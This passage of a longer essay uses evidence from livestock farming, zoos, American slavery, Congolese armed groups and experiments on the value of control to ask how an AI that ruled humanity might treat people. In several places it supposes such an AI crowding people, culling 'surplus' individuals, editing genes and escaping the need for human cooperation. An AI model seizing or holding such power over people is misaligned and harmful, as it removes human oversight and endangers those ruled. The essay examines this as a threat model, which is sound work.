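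Farmers are less likely to cull a cow who gives a lot of milk, which complicates the link between high yield and early death. In Canada, low production accounted for only 7 percent of culling between 2014 and 2019, far less than infertility, disease and injury. These early deaths do not always maximize profit. Oltenacu and Broom cite a calculation that farms would profit most if cows completed six milking periods, but the average Austrian Holstein had only 3.3 calves in 2007. A farmer who replaces a sick cow early loses money, but may lose more by keeping her.

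### Why a crowded shed can pay

A farmer who owns a shed wants the most profit from the building, which is different from the most profit from each bird. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bird alone on a square metre would earn nearly 60 pence, and that each bird in that space reduces the earnings of every bird there by 2 pence, because crowding slows growth and spreads disease. With n birds per square metre, each earns 60 − 2n pence and the square metre earns

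n(60 − 2n).

| Birds per square metre | Profit per bird | Profit per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50p | 250p |
| 10 | 40p | 400p |
| 15 | 30p | 450p |
| 20 | 20p | 400p |

The farmer does best with 15 birds. The fifteenth bird earns 30 pence and costs the other fourteen a total of 28 pence, so adding it gains the farmer 2 pence. A sixteenth would earn 28 pence and cost the others 30, so adding it would lose the farmer 2 pence. Every bird would do better with fewer neighbours, but the farmer has no reason to remove any of them.

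The example includes only harm that reduces profit, so it would leave out a sore foot that doesn't slow a bird's growth. The farmer resembles the owner in the earlier economic example who could breed as many people as a fixed budget would support, except that the farmer is limited by floor space instead of money.

Real farms follow the same pattern up to a point. According to the review *Animal welfare and efficient farming*, financial returns from broilers rise with stocking density, but so do lameness, bruising and scratching. In *Animal welfare and sustainability in pork production*, a 2026 pilot study of North American pig farmers and vets, one participant described a farm making $3 per pig, where spending more than the available cash would end the business. Another participant found pain medication hard to justify without a direct financial return.

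### Breeding animals to fit the system

Farmers who cannot get more from an animal by changing its surroundings can breed a different one. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison of a 1957 line of chickens with a 2001 commercial breed. At 42 days old, the 1957 birds weighed 0.54 kg and the 2001 birds weighed 2.67 kg. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* reports that breast muscle makes up about 9 percent of a five-week-old bird's weight in an old line and nearly 18 percent in a modern one.

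Birds with these genes are difficult to keep alive long enough to breed, and those that grow fastest tend to reproduce less well. Farmers therefore limit how much the parent birds eat, even though the birds have inherited a large appetite. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* describes this restriction as increasingly severe.

Breeding broilers to grow even faster would now gain farmers little. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that broilers growing at their apparent biological limit would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than today's birds and eat 8 percent less. Returning to slower-growing birds would be expensive, though, because a bird that took 56 days to reach the same weight would need 27 percent more feed energy than today's birds.

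Breeders could also try to produce animals that mind their conditions less. The philosopher Paul B. Thompson discussed a real example in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement* (2008), a line of hens that are born blind and seem to suffer less from crowding than hens that can see. If welfare means only the absence of distress, a farmer might improve it by switching to blind hens without changing the shed. Many people find this repugnant, even when they cannot point to a hen that is worse off. A ruler who could redesign people could likewise make them mind their conditions less. This would produce the extreme form of an adaptive preference, because nobody would ever have wanted anything else.

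### What has improved conditions

Conditions on farms have sometimes improved, partly through law. European Union rules allow at most 42 kg of live broiler chicken per square metre, and UK codes allow 39 kg. Rayner and colleagues report that most British retailers ask for no more than 38 kg and some higher-welfare brands for no more than 34 kg, while campaigners want a limit of 30 kg. Each stricter limit comes from people who care more about the birds and usually reduces what a farmer can earn from a shed.

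Campaigners have also put pressure on companies. According to *A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type*, several major companies and retailers promised that by 2026 they would sell only chicken raised to higher standards, including healthier breeds. In 2020, Rayner and colleagues wrote that slow-growing birds made up about 11 percent of the UK market.

Some improvements served farmers' interests. In Norway, mastitis treatments rose from 0.15 per cow per year in 1975 to 0.44 in 1994, then fell to 0.23 by 2002. Oltenacu and Broom present the decline as evidence that breeding for resistance to mastitis works. Disease reduces yield and costs money to treat, and they estimate that British breeders could increase their economic gains by up to 80 percent if they selected for fertility and mastitis resistance as well as milk. Breeders had overlooked this profitable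 form of care for decades because they focused on yield.

McInerney argues that better welfare would add little to food prices, since the farmer's costs make up at most half the price of milk or eggs and much less of the price of a burger. But a single farmer who spends more may be unable to recover the money, and many shoppers don't know how the animals lived. Laws and retailers' standards help by requiring the same from every supplier. As Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out about egg farms, this pressure comes from outsiders who care about the animals. An AI that ruled everyone would answer to no legislature or customers, so only the improvements that benefited the AI would remain.

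### Horses after the engine

Horses show what can happen when a keeper no longer has a stake in an animal's output. The US agricultural census of 1920 counted about 19.8 million horses and 5.4 million mules on farms. By 1960, tractors and trucks had taken over most of their work, and the Department of Agriculture put the combined number at about 3.1 million, a drop of nearly 90 percent.

A horse works for perhaps fifteen years, so numbers could fall this quickly largely because farmers stopped breeding replacements, though they also sold many horses for slaughter. Farmers could cause this decline without disliking horses, simply by each deciding that the next foal was not worth its feed.

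The number of horses also stopped falling well before it reached zero. The 2022 agricultural census counted about 2.4 million horses and ponies on farms, not including the many kept elsewhere. Most American horses are now used for riding, sport or company, and some probably live better than cart horses did. People kept horses because they enjoyed them, and machines could not replace that enjoyment as easily as they replaced pulling power.

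### Longer lives in zoos, with exceptions

Zoos also keep animals for reasons other than their work or produce. *Comparative Analyses of Longevity and Senescence Reveal Variable Survival Benefits of Living in Zoos across Mammals* (Tidière et al., 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of more than 50 mammal species. In over 80 percent of the species, animals generally lived longer in zoos. Short-lived species benefited most, since zoos protect them from predators, disease and competition. Long-lived species gained less because fewer of their adults die early in the wild.

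Elephants were an exception. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb et al., 2008) used records of more than 4,500 animals to compare females in European zoos with populations in Africa and Asia. African elephants born in zoos had a median lifespan of 16.9 years. In Kenya's Amboseli National Park, the median was 56.0 years for natural deaths and 35.9 years when elephants killed by people were included. For Asian elephants, the median was 18.9 years among those born in zoos and 41.7 years among those working for a state timber company in Myanmar.

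The timber elephants make it hard to say whether animals fare better when their keeper wants output or company. Their owner wanted their labour, yet they lived more than twice as long as elephants whose keepers wanted only to own and breed them. They also spent their nights foraging in the forest with other elephants. How an animal spends its time may matter more than what its keeper wants from it.

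Later findings are more favorable to zoos. In *The Historical Development of Zoo Elephant Survivorship* (2023), Scherer and colleagues found that adult survival in European and North American zoos had improved significantly since 1910 in both species. Zoo elephants now survive better than some populations outside zoos and worse than others. The 2008 findings may have contributed to the improvement, since they led to much research on elephant welfare and to changes in how zoos keep elephants. Zoos had reasons to respond, including their reputation and the difficulty of replacing elephants that died.

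### Animals that live long and pace

Survival is a poor guide to how captive predators spend their days. *Captivity Effects on Wide-Ranging Carnivores* (Clubb and Mason, 2003) compared 35 species and found that those with the largest territories in the wild paced the most in captivity and lost the most infants. A typical polar bear enclosure was about one-millionth the size of the smallest territory a wild polar bear uses. The paper concluded that zoos should either keep such animals very differently or stop keeping them.

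Bandeli and colleagues (2023) revised the explanation in *The Welfare Problems of Wide-Ranging Carnivora Reflect Naturally Itinerant Lifestyles*. They traced the problem to a way of life in which an animal keeps moving to different places. Access to several places in turn might therefore help more than a somewhat larger enclosure.

Polar bears can also live long lives in zoos while behaving abnormally. In a 2023 study of four marine mammals, Tidière and colleagues found that zoo polar bears had come to live longer than wild ones. A zoo that judged its care by lifespan would count a long-lived bear as a success even if it spent much of the day pacing.

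### Breeding plans and surplus animals

Zoos in Europe and North America manage many species as shared populations. Coordinators use family records to decide which animals should breed together and which should move to another zoo. A common aim is to preserve 90 percent of a population's genetic diversity for 100 years. Coordinators therefore place a high value on animals with rare genes and can more easily do without those that have many relatives.

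In February 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe whose genes were already common in the European breeding programme. Staff dissected the body in front of visitors and fed much of it to the lions. Another zoo had offered to take him, but Copenhagen Zoo argued that his place there should go to a giraffe with rarer genes. In July 2025, Nuremberg Zoo killed 12 healthy baboons because the group had outgrown its enclosure.

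Zoos could avoid many such deaths with contraception, which many North American zoos prefer. Copenhagen's staff objected that contraceptives have side effects and that animals benefit from mating and raising young. They cared about welfare, and had some reason to think that a giraffe with a natural life and an early death was better off than one that never bred. But the zoo made that judgement on the giraffe's behalf, and it decided how many giraffes could live based on the interests of the collection.

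An AI that wanted humanity to continue might reason in the same way. Its stake would be in the population, so it could protect the species for thousands of years while treating particular people as surplus, perhaps starting with those who have many living relatives.

### Giving animals a choice

Researchers have also tested whether captive animals benefit from control over their surroundings. In *Enclosure Choice and Well-Being in Giant Pandas* (2005), Owen and colleagues studied two pandas at San Diego Zoo. When the pandas could move freely between their exhibit and an indoor room, they showed fewer signs of agitation and had lower levels of a stress hormone in their urine. The study included only two animals, so the result is suggestive at best. The extra space may also have helped, whether or not the choice did.

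Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of having control from the effect of what control provides. Hanson, Larson and Snowdon (1976) exposed rhesus monkeys to loud noise. Some could stop it by pressing a lever, while others heard the same noise but could not stop it. The monkeys without control had raised levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, while those with control had levels similar to monkeys that heard no noise.

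In *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) gave one group of infant monkeys levers and other devices they could work to get food, water and treats. A second group received the same items at the same times, regardless of their own behavior. The infants that had grown up with control were later less afraid of a mechanical toy and explored an unfamiliar room more readily.

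These experiments suggest that animals may benefit from some control over their immediate surroundings, even when a keeper provides everything else they need. A ruler interested only in welfare would therefore have a reason to give its subjects that kind of control. But it could do so without giving up any real power, just as the monkeys could control the noise and the treats while remaining under the researchers' control.

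### What carries over to people

The incentives behind crowding, breeding and culling do not depend on the animal's species. An AI that earned more by crowding people into a building would have the same reason to do it as a farmer has to crowd chickens. Broken keels in hens are probably the most worrying precedent, because the injury is common and serious but does little to stop them from laying. People can also keep working while in pain or deeply unhappy.

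Unlike chickens, people can describe what is wrong with them. Trained vets had to use a scoring system to show that over a quarter of broilers walked badly, whereas a lame person would say so. Such reports would help a custodian who wanted to know about problems. A ruler interested only in output would find complaints useful when they revealed a threat to production and a nuisance otherwise.

Unlike livestock, people can also plan and act together to demand better conditions. Workers who depend on one another can strike, hide what they produce or sabotage machines. A human ruler has to take into account organized resistance that a farmer doesn't face. An AI would have less reason to do so if it no longer needed people's cooperation or could foresee their plans.

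People's understanding of their position could make their lives worse as well as better. Marius presumably didn't know that anyone was calculating the value of his genes, but people under a similar policy would know that they might become surplus, and would fear for themselves and their children. Even a comfortable person may mind being property, and we couldn't learn that from measurements of cows.

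Selective breeding would also take much longer with people. Chickens can breed within months of hatching, so breeders transformed the broiler in a few decades. The same number of human generations would take many centuries. An AI might be willing to wait that long if it expected to live indefinitely, and it would not need to wait if it could edit genes.

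## Evidence from people owned or ruled for profit

Slaveholders in the American South had much the same financial reason to look after the people they owned as a farmer has to look after livestock, and some defenders of slavery argued that this incentive was enough to protect the enslaved. Historians can check that argument against shipping lists and plantation books. For rulers who tax people without owning them, the best evidence concerns armed groups in eastern Congo.

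### The owner's interest as a defence of slavery

In *Sociology for the South* (1854), the Virginia lawyer George Fitzhugh argued that self-interest would stop a master from cutting a slave's allowance "in infancy or sickness, for he might lose the slave by so doing". When he discussed slaves in old age, Fitzhugh relied on the master's feelings instead. A slave who could no longer work cost money to feed and brought in none, so self-interest gave the master no reason to keep feeding him.

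In *Cannibals All!* (1857), excerpted on the site Teaching American History, Fitzhugh said that employers of free labour made larger profits than slaveholders because they left workers to support their families on a pittance. An employer who can replace a sick worker the next morning has less reason than an owner to pay for a doctor. But a free worker can look for a better employer, and an owner has a financial reason to care for a slave only while the slave is worth more than he costs to keep.

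In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman hypothesized that slaveholders were rational capitalists who took good care of their human investments, and that slaves willingly cooperated to raise output, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Reckoning with Slavery*. Fogel and Engerman estimated that buying a slave returned about 10 percent a year. They did not think that care alone explained the profits. According to The Economic Historian's *Slavery Power and Cliometrics* (2020), they traced the productivity of large plantations to gang labour, which they believed free workers would have refused.

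Critics attacked both the statistics and the conclusions. Fogel and Engerman had used a Louisiana planter's diary to calculate an average of 0.7 whippings per field hand per year. The historian Herbert Gutman replied that the same diary recorded a whipping every four or five days. Everyone on the plantation would have known about these whippings, so a low average per person is a poor measure of how much people worked out of fear.

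The economist Richard Sutch disputed Fogel and Engerman's estimate of how well slaves ate. They had calculated how much food remained on plantations after other uses, which gives an average for everyone who lived there. Steckel (1986) points out in *A Peculiar Population* that this method reveals little about differences between ages, which he found to be very large.

### Small children and tall adults

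In 1807, Congress passed a law that banned the import of slaves from Africa but still allowed owners to ship slaves along the American coast. To prevent smuggling, the law required captains to list each slave's name, age, sex, height and colour. Steckel (2004), in *Fluctuations in a Dreadful Childhood*, collected all the lists available at the National Archives. After removing duplicates, he had 27,580 lists covering 146,168 people. Nearly a quarter of these people came from Virginia, and 57 percent went to New Orleans.

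Height is useful evidence because children's growth depends on how much nourishment is left after the demands of disease and work. The table compares the heights of the people on the lists with modern American standards, using figures from *A Dreadful Childhood* (Steckel 2017). A percentile of 2 means that about 98 in 100 people of the same age and sex today would be taller.

| Age | Males: inches below modern average | Males: percentile | Females: inches below modern average | Females: percentile |
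|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| 14 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| 18 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 16.6 |
| 23–49 | 2.5 | 16 | 1.3 | 29 |

The young children were smaller than children in the slums of twentieth-century Lagos. In most populations with children this small, the adults are also very small, but these children regained much of the lost height in their teens. The gap widened just before the recovery partly because their growth spurt came late, as is common in undernourished children.

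Children began regular field work at about age ten. Work uses energy and would normally slow growth, so Steckel infers that their food improved by more than enough to offset the extra energy they used.

### Infant deaths and the mothers' work

Many plantation lists omit babies who died soon after birth, so Steckel (1985), in *Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the Heights of Children*, estimated birth weights from the heights of three- and four-year-olds, using the relationship between the two in poor twentieth-century populations. His average estimate was about 5.1 pounds. He calculated that at that weight about 152 in every 1,000 babies would die within a month. The records of eleven large plantations showed only 58 per 1,000. Adding deaths in the rest of the first year, he concluded that 30 to 35 percent of infants died before their first birthday.

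This estimate is indirect, and the relationship between birth weight and height comes from only eight pairs of measurements. But McDevitt-Irwin reached a similar figure, about 300 deaths per 1,000 between roughly 1850 and 1860, from the proportion of girls among surviving children. Infant girls survive hardship better than boys, so an unusually high proportion of girls is a sign that many infants have died.

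The mothers' work probably contributed to these deaths. *Dimensions and Determinants of Early Childhood Health and Mortality Among American Slaves* (Steckel 1985) examined births on five cotton plantations. On the three with the more plausible records, stillbirths and deaths in the first month were about five times as common in the worst six months of the year as in the best six. Across all five, deaths in the first month, excluding stillbirths, were 2.7 times as common. The deaths were concentrated among babies born in late winter, in early spring and during the autumn harvest. Cotton-picking records show that a woman's output fell only gradually as the birth approached, dropped sharply from a week before it to three weeks after, and then rose rapidly.

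Steckel doubts that owners deliberately caused low birth weights. They could weigh the cotton a pregnant woman picked, but they could not see how the work affected the fetus, and the earliest studies suggesting that rest in pregnancy helps babies grow date from the late 1800s.

Owners might not have acted very differently if they had known more. A typical mother may have been worth 15 times as much as a newborn. At a return of 10 percent, she earned her owner the price of about one and a half newborns a year, so a month's rest cost him about an eighth of a newborn's price. He would have gained from letting her rest only if it noticeably improved the baby's chances of survival.

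### Why feeding children did not pay

Fitzhugh was wrong about infancy, and Steckel's calculations suggest why. Pork was the most expensive part of the diet, and owners advised one another to give children little meat. A child who ate more meat would grow into a taller adult, and each extra inch of height raised a slave's price by about 1.4 percent. Steckel compared this gain with the price of the pork.

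He assumed the children were getting half the protein they needed. Even if better food halved child deaths and let children start work at eight, the owner would have earned only 1.2 percent a year on the extra meat, compared with about 10 percent from buying another slave. Much of the problem was the wait, because at 10 percent interest a dollar received in ten years is worth only 39 cents today.

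The result depends heavily on how hungry the children were. In Steckel's later calculations, feeding them properly would have returned almost 15 percent if they lacked a tenth of the protein they needed and 8 percent if they lacked a fifth, but would have lost money if they lacked more than about half. A profit-seeking owner would therefore have corrected a slight shortage but not a severe one. Nobody knows how large the shortage was, though the children's heights suggest that it was not slight. Poor food in early childhood can also impair mental development, which a planter who wanted field hands might never have noticed.

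Steckel also tested whether owners responded to prices. He built an index of how fast children grew each year by comparing average heights among children born in the same year, such as those measured at age five and those measured a year later at age six. Growth was faster about three years after slaves became more expensive relative to pork, and slower after wet weather, which probably spread parasites and mosquitoes. Slave prices and weather together accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the index.

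This is weaker evidence than the heights themselves. It rests on 39 yearly figures, each averaged with those of neighbouring years, and Steckel chose the time lags that fitted best. Most of the children were over ten, so we can't tell from the figures whether owners changed the food or the workload.

### Other explanations for the growth pattern

Some critics blame disease for the enslaved children's small size. Hookworm and malaria can stunt a child who has enough to eat, and intestinal worms would have taken some of the nutrients from any better diet. Steckel replies that the children's growth recovered when they started working in the fields, and that disease is unlikely to have eased at just that age. Disease could still explain much of the stunting in early childhood, even if better food explains the recovery.

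Owners may also have followed custom. Medical writers of the time recommended starchy food for infants, and a planter who believed them could have underfed children without considering profit. Custom and profit are hard to separate, because a cheap custom that did not reduce the workforce would have lasted. But if custom was the main cause, the stunting shows only that the owner's interest was not enough to end a harmful habit.

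The pattern could be partly an illusion if traders mainly shipped tall young adults, or if short children died before they could grow up. Steckel found the same pattern in every region, and he calculated that the deaths of shorter children could account for less than 1 percent of the recovery. In *Trader Selectivity and Measured Catch-Up Growth of American Slaves*, Steckel and Ziebarth (2016) concluded that traders' selection had a negligible effect compared with about four inches of catch-up growth. In *A Peculiar Sample*, Pritchett and Freudenberger (2016) replied that Steckel and Ziebarth had misclassified some shippers and undercounted the slaves that traders shipped, and so understated the bias. The amount of recovery is therefore uncertain, but a preference for tall adults would not explain why the young children were so small.

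### Population growth in the United States and decline in the Caribbean

Slave ships landed roughly 400,000 Africans in what became the United States, and by 1860 nearly 4 million people were enslaved there. The ships landed more than 2 million in Britain's Caribbean colonies, where only about 670,000 people were enslaved when Parliament's abolition act took effect in 1834. The enslaved population of the United States grew through births, while most sugar colonies needed a constant supply of captives to replace those who died.

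The American slave population grew by more than 2 percent a year even though about a third of infants died, because women had many children. Its growth therefore did not mean that slaves lived well. Caribbean slaves seem to have fared worse. Steckel notes that adolescents in St Lucia and Trinidad recovered much less of their lost height than those in the United States, and suggests that poorer food, heavier work, more infections and alcohol in pregnancy may have contributed.

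One explanation is that Caribbean planters could replace people cheaply. Suppose, with invented figures, that feeding a child costs 3 a year for the ten years before work begins. With interest at 10 percent, that comes to about 48. If a new worker costs 60 to buy, a child who survives saves the owner 12 in ten years' time, which is worth about 5 today. He would therefore pay no more than 5 to save a newborn's life. If the price of a worker rises to 150, he would pay up to about 39. If the price falls below 48, he loses money on every child who survives.

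As captives became more expensive in the late eighteenth century and the end of the slave trade seemed likely, some owners in the British Caribbean began to reward mothers and midwives and to lighten the work of pregnant women. The American ban on importing captives, which took effect in 1808, also gave owners a greater stake in births.

Price cannot be the whole explanation, because the timing does not fit well enough. In Virginia and Maryland, the enslaved population was growing naturally by the mid-eighteenth century, when planters could still buy captives from Africa. Britain ended its slave trade in 1807, but Jamaica's enslaved population still fell from about 350,000 to about 310,000 by 1834. Part of this decline occurred because the trade had brought more men than women and left an ageing population. Barbados had relied less on recent arrivals, and its enslaved population grew during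 these years even though the island produced sugar.

Louisiana is a useful comparison because its sugar planters bought slaves under the same laws and in the same market as cotton planters. The historian Michael Tadman found that deaths exceeded births in Louisiana's sugar districts too. Planters there preferred to buy young men, and the harvest required long, exhausting shifts. Steckel's plantation records suggest that infants past their first month had lower mortality on sugar plantations, but the records include only one sugar plantation.

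Owners' willingness to spend money on keeping people alive depended on the price of replacing them, while the amount needed to keep them alive depended on the crop. An AI that could build a machine to replace a worker would be like a planter who could buy captives cheaply. It would have little reason to pay for raising children, even if it took good care of the adults it already had.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

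An armed group that taxes a village does not own the people in it, so its stake is closer to that of Olson's stationary bandit. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) studies many such groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The research team reconstructed a yearly history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites, starting in 1995. Written records were scarce, so surveyors spent a week in each village interviewing households and working with local history specialists, then compared the accounts. People may still have misremembered dates or avoided sensitive subjects.

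He used two changes in world prices to see when armed groups settled. In 2000, speculation over the PlayStation 2 raised the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, from $90 to $590 a kilogram before the price collapsed. Gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset. Gold is much harder to tax than coltan because a miner digs only a few grams of it a day, which are easy to hide, compared with about 20 kilograms of coltan, which porters carry out in large bags.

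When coltan became more valuable, armed groups fought over the mines and then settled there. They taxed the ore as it left and provided security. When gold became more valuable, they settled instead in the villages where the miners' families lived. They sold work permits, taxed the food markets and set up offices to collect the money.

The coltan boom also led groups to dismantle the tax offices and courts they had been running in villages near coltan mines. They had less reason to maintain them because they could collect more money at the mine. This resembles the oil state that depends less on its citizens, but here the change took only a few years.

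Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by combining cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive because the groom's family pays a bride price) and the number of people moving into a village. The results depended on who was in control.

| Ruling group | Share of periods of control | Periods in which households called it legitimate | Association with welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village militias | 18% | 75% | No clear effect |
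| Regional militias | 19% | 20% | Positive |
| Congolese army units acting for themselves | 26% | 69% | Positive |
| External groups, often tied to foreign interests | 37% | 17% | No clear effect |

External groups ran tax administrations about as often as regional militias did and were as likely to provide security at the mines, but households gained nothing measurable from their rule. Profiting from people's output was therefore not enough to improve their lives. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference to militias and army units giving some weight to the population's welfare. External groups were also more violent, carrying out 60 percent of the recorded attacks on villages, which may explain part of the result.

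Groups may also have chosen villages that were already becoming richer. To address this, he compared villages that groups left because of a 2003 peace agreement with villages that had no armed ruler. Militia rule raised the welfare index by 0.71 standard deviations, a substantial effect, while rule by the main external group had no clear effect. This comparison is valid only if the withdrawals were the only reason the agreement affected the two sets of villages differently.

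Welfare and approval did not always go together. Regional militias account for the welfare gains under militia rule, but households called them legitimate in only a fifth of the periods when those militias ruled. Village militias were much more popular but brought no clear gain. A separate test of people's unconscious associations was more favourable to the well-known militias, so measured approval depends partly on the method used.

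The Congo evidence also supports Olson's argument about patience. *On the Ends of the State*, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, studies a military operation that stopped rebels from taxing certain villages. The rebels responded by plundering people they had previously preferred to tax. This did not happen where the government negotiated with the rebels instead.

### Freedoms that owners and rulers withheld

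Some freedoms would have reduced the owner's income. Fogel and Engerman argued that gang labour made slaves more productive. If they were right, slaves who could choose their work would have left the gangs and produced less, though critics doubt that gangs raised output so much. After emancipation, Black women worked far fewer hours. Their children's chances of survival later improved, although medicine and sanitation were improving too.

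Enslaved parents also lacked control over family life. If they had decided how to divide the food, they would probably have given more of it to hungry children, even when an owner could earn more by spending the money elsewhere. They could not prevent separation either. The University of Iowa's *Economist's study reveals how badly family bonds were broken by slavery* (2013) reports that the people traders shipped west were likely to be young men sold away from their families.

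Denying slaves an education is harder to explain by profit, because a slave who could read and keep accounts was more useful in many jobs. Thompson expects that an AI that enslaved people would educate them if that raised output. But several southern states made it illegal to teach slaves to read, especially after Nat Turner's rebellion in 1831. Steckel's figures for four southern states show that 35 percent of Black men and 12 percent of Black women born in the early 1850s were literate in 1900, compared with over half of both men and women born in the late 1870s. The later generation also had more schools, so the ban does not explain the whole difference.

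An individual owner could profit from a literate slave, but a slave who could write could also forge travel passes or help organize a revolt, which put every owner at risk. Owners therefore had a reason to support a ban on slave literacy even though it reduced their own income. Many southern states also made it harder to free slaves, although Fenoaltea found that the promise of freedom could encourage careful work. These laws fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that rulers block improvements that threaten their power, except that the slaveholders acted together to protect the system of slavery.

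Armed groups in Congo restricted political life for similar reasons. They replaced traditional chiefs in 55 percent of their periods of control and ruled through the chiefs in the rest. In 17 percent of these periods, they conducted witch-hunts against spiritual leaders who opposed them. They ran propaganda campaigns in 41 percent, and these may have produced some of the approval that households reported.

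### Why fear of revolt complicates the comparison

People who own or rule others for profit need helpers, whom they have to pay and keep loyal, and who can refuse orders or change sides. Slaveholders needed overseers, patrols and the help of white neighbours, many of whom owned no slaves. Congolese armed groups need fighters, tax collectors and informants. One group, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages with 2,377 members. It held a census, ran its own courts and tried to persuade villagers to support it and join.

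An AI that could enforce its rule with machines would not need to treat people well to recruit them as enforcers, or avoid brutality that might turn those enforcers against it. It might allow people to read, travel and meet, because it would have little to fear from them. The planters' reason for leaving children hungry would remain, because it came from the price of meat and the long wait for a return on feeding them.

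In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, enslaved people outnumbered white colonists by more than ten to one. They rose up in 1791, and the colony became independent as Haiti in 1804. Slaveholders elsewhere knew this, and it influenced what they forbade and how harshly they dared to treat the people they enslaved. Their records cannot show how they would have treated those people if revolt had been impossible.

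## Experiments and surveys on what people would accept

Volunteers in an experiment can object safely, unlike enslaved people, whose owners could therefore claim that they were content. Researchers can offer volunteers more money in exchange for less control, or ask whether they would give up control altogether. The losses are small or hypothetical, so the answers are only a rough guide to how people would respond to a ruler.

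### What people pay to decide for themselves

People may want control only because they expect to make better decisions than anyone else would. An AI ruler could remove that reason by making better decisions than they do, but people who value control for its own sake would still have a reason to want it.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, separated the two motives with a quiz. Participants estimated how likely they were to answer one question correctly and how likely a partner was to answer another. They also chose which of the two answers to bet on. Someone who wanted only money would bet on whichever answer she thought more likely to be right. If participants had all done this, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of decisions, but they did so in 64.9 percent. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of the expected earnings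 from these bets to keep control. For example, someone who puts her own chances at 60 percent and her partner's at 66 percent gives up about 9 percent of her expected earnings by betting on herself.

Overconfidence also played a part. An earlier version of *The Control Premium* reports that participants bet on themselves 20 percent more often than people with accurate beliefs would have if they were trying to earn the most money. Only about a third of that difference had to come from a wish for control.

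*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports a more elaborate experiment with students in Zurich. Each participant could make a business decision herself or hand it to an agent, and whoever decided also chose how much to spend on making the project succeed. The participant stated the least the agent would have to spend for her to delegate. At that level, the two options should be worth the same to her. The researchers later showed her the chances and payoffs of both options as ordinary lotteries, with no decision attached, and asked how much certain money each was worth. On average, participants valued the lottery from delegating about 17 percent more than the one from keeping control, so they had demanded a better gamble before they would let someone else decide.

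Taken literally, these figures suggest that an AI could buy people's control for a modest increase in income. Someone who would give up 15 percent of her income to stay in charge would accept a ruler who raised it by about 18 percent, and a superintelligence could probably offer far more. But the participants priced control over one small decision and kept control of the rest of their lives. They could also expect the experimenter to pay them, whereas someone who hands all control to a ruler has no such assurance.

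A little influence may satisfy much of people's wish for control. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes earlier research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted outcomes far better than they could, unless they were allowed to alter the result slightly. A ruler that wanted willing subjects could let them make such adjustments while giving up little.

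### Choice in a nursing home

Nursing home residents give up more control than quiz participants, and for much longer. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that some residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost no decisions to make. In a Connecticut home, they randomly assigned treatments to two floors with similar residents.

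In a 1976 study by Langer and Rodin, a nursing home's administrator told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could make various choices, and each had a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff watered the plants. Langer and Rodin found that the fourth-floor residents improved more in alertness, activity and general well-being. In the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, average happiness scores rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. Only 45 residents, about half of those in the study, supplied these scores.

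The study became famous for its follow-up. Eighteen months later, 7 of 47 residents in the group with more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group. Rodin and Langer first reported that the difference was highly significant, then published a correction because they had miscalculated its significance. The psychologist Christopher Green (2014) notes that the corrected p-value was about 0.08. If the treatment had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8 times in 100. With equal death rates, about ten people would have died in each group, so the finding depends on about three fewer deaths in one group and three more in the other.

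In *Hotels and houseplants*, Hall points out a more basic problem, which is that everyone on a floor received the same treatment. Healthier residents, sunnier rooms or better staff on the fourth floor could therefore explain the result. But the study was too small to support Hall's conclusion that the treatment had no true effect on mortality, since it could easily have missed a real one. The happiness scores are somewhat more convincing because they measure change within each floor, though a change of staff on one floor could still have caused the difference.

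Another experiment from 1976 suggests that control may not have been what helped. The psychologist Richard Schulz had students visit retirement home residents. Some residents chose when the visits took place, some only knew the times in advance, and others had visits without warning. Those who knew the times did about as well as those who chose them, and both groups did better than the rest. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents after the visits ended and found that the two groups that had benefited had declined.

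A custodian AI would therefore have some reason to give people predictable lives and choices, and more reason not to take either away later. As in the monkey experiments, the choices in Langer and Rodin's study gave residents no real power, because the administrator decided which choices they could make.

### Entering and leaving the experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. A user might seem to write a great poem or to love someone who loved her back, and would not know that the machine was producing these experiences. In the 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Nozick asks, "Would you choose to do this for the rest of your life?" Many philosophers expected people to refuse,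 and took this as strong evidence that a good life involves more than good experiences.

Unlike the experience machine, an AI custodian could give people real friends, real forests and real work while withholding only power, so someone who rejects the machine because it is unreal might still accept the custodian. Users of the machine also choose their own experiences, which gives them more say than a zoo animal has. But in both cases, people would be deciding whether to enter an irreversible arrangement that would make them happier.

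In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) presented Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and about 84 percent preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version and found a smaller majority, 71 percent.

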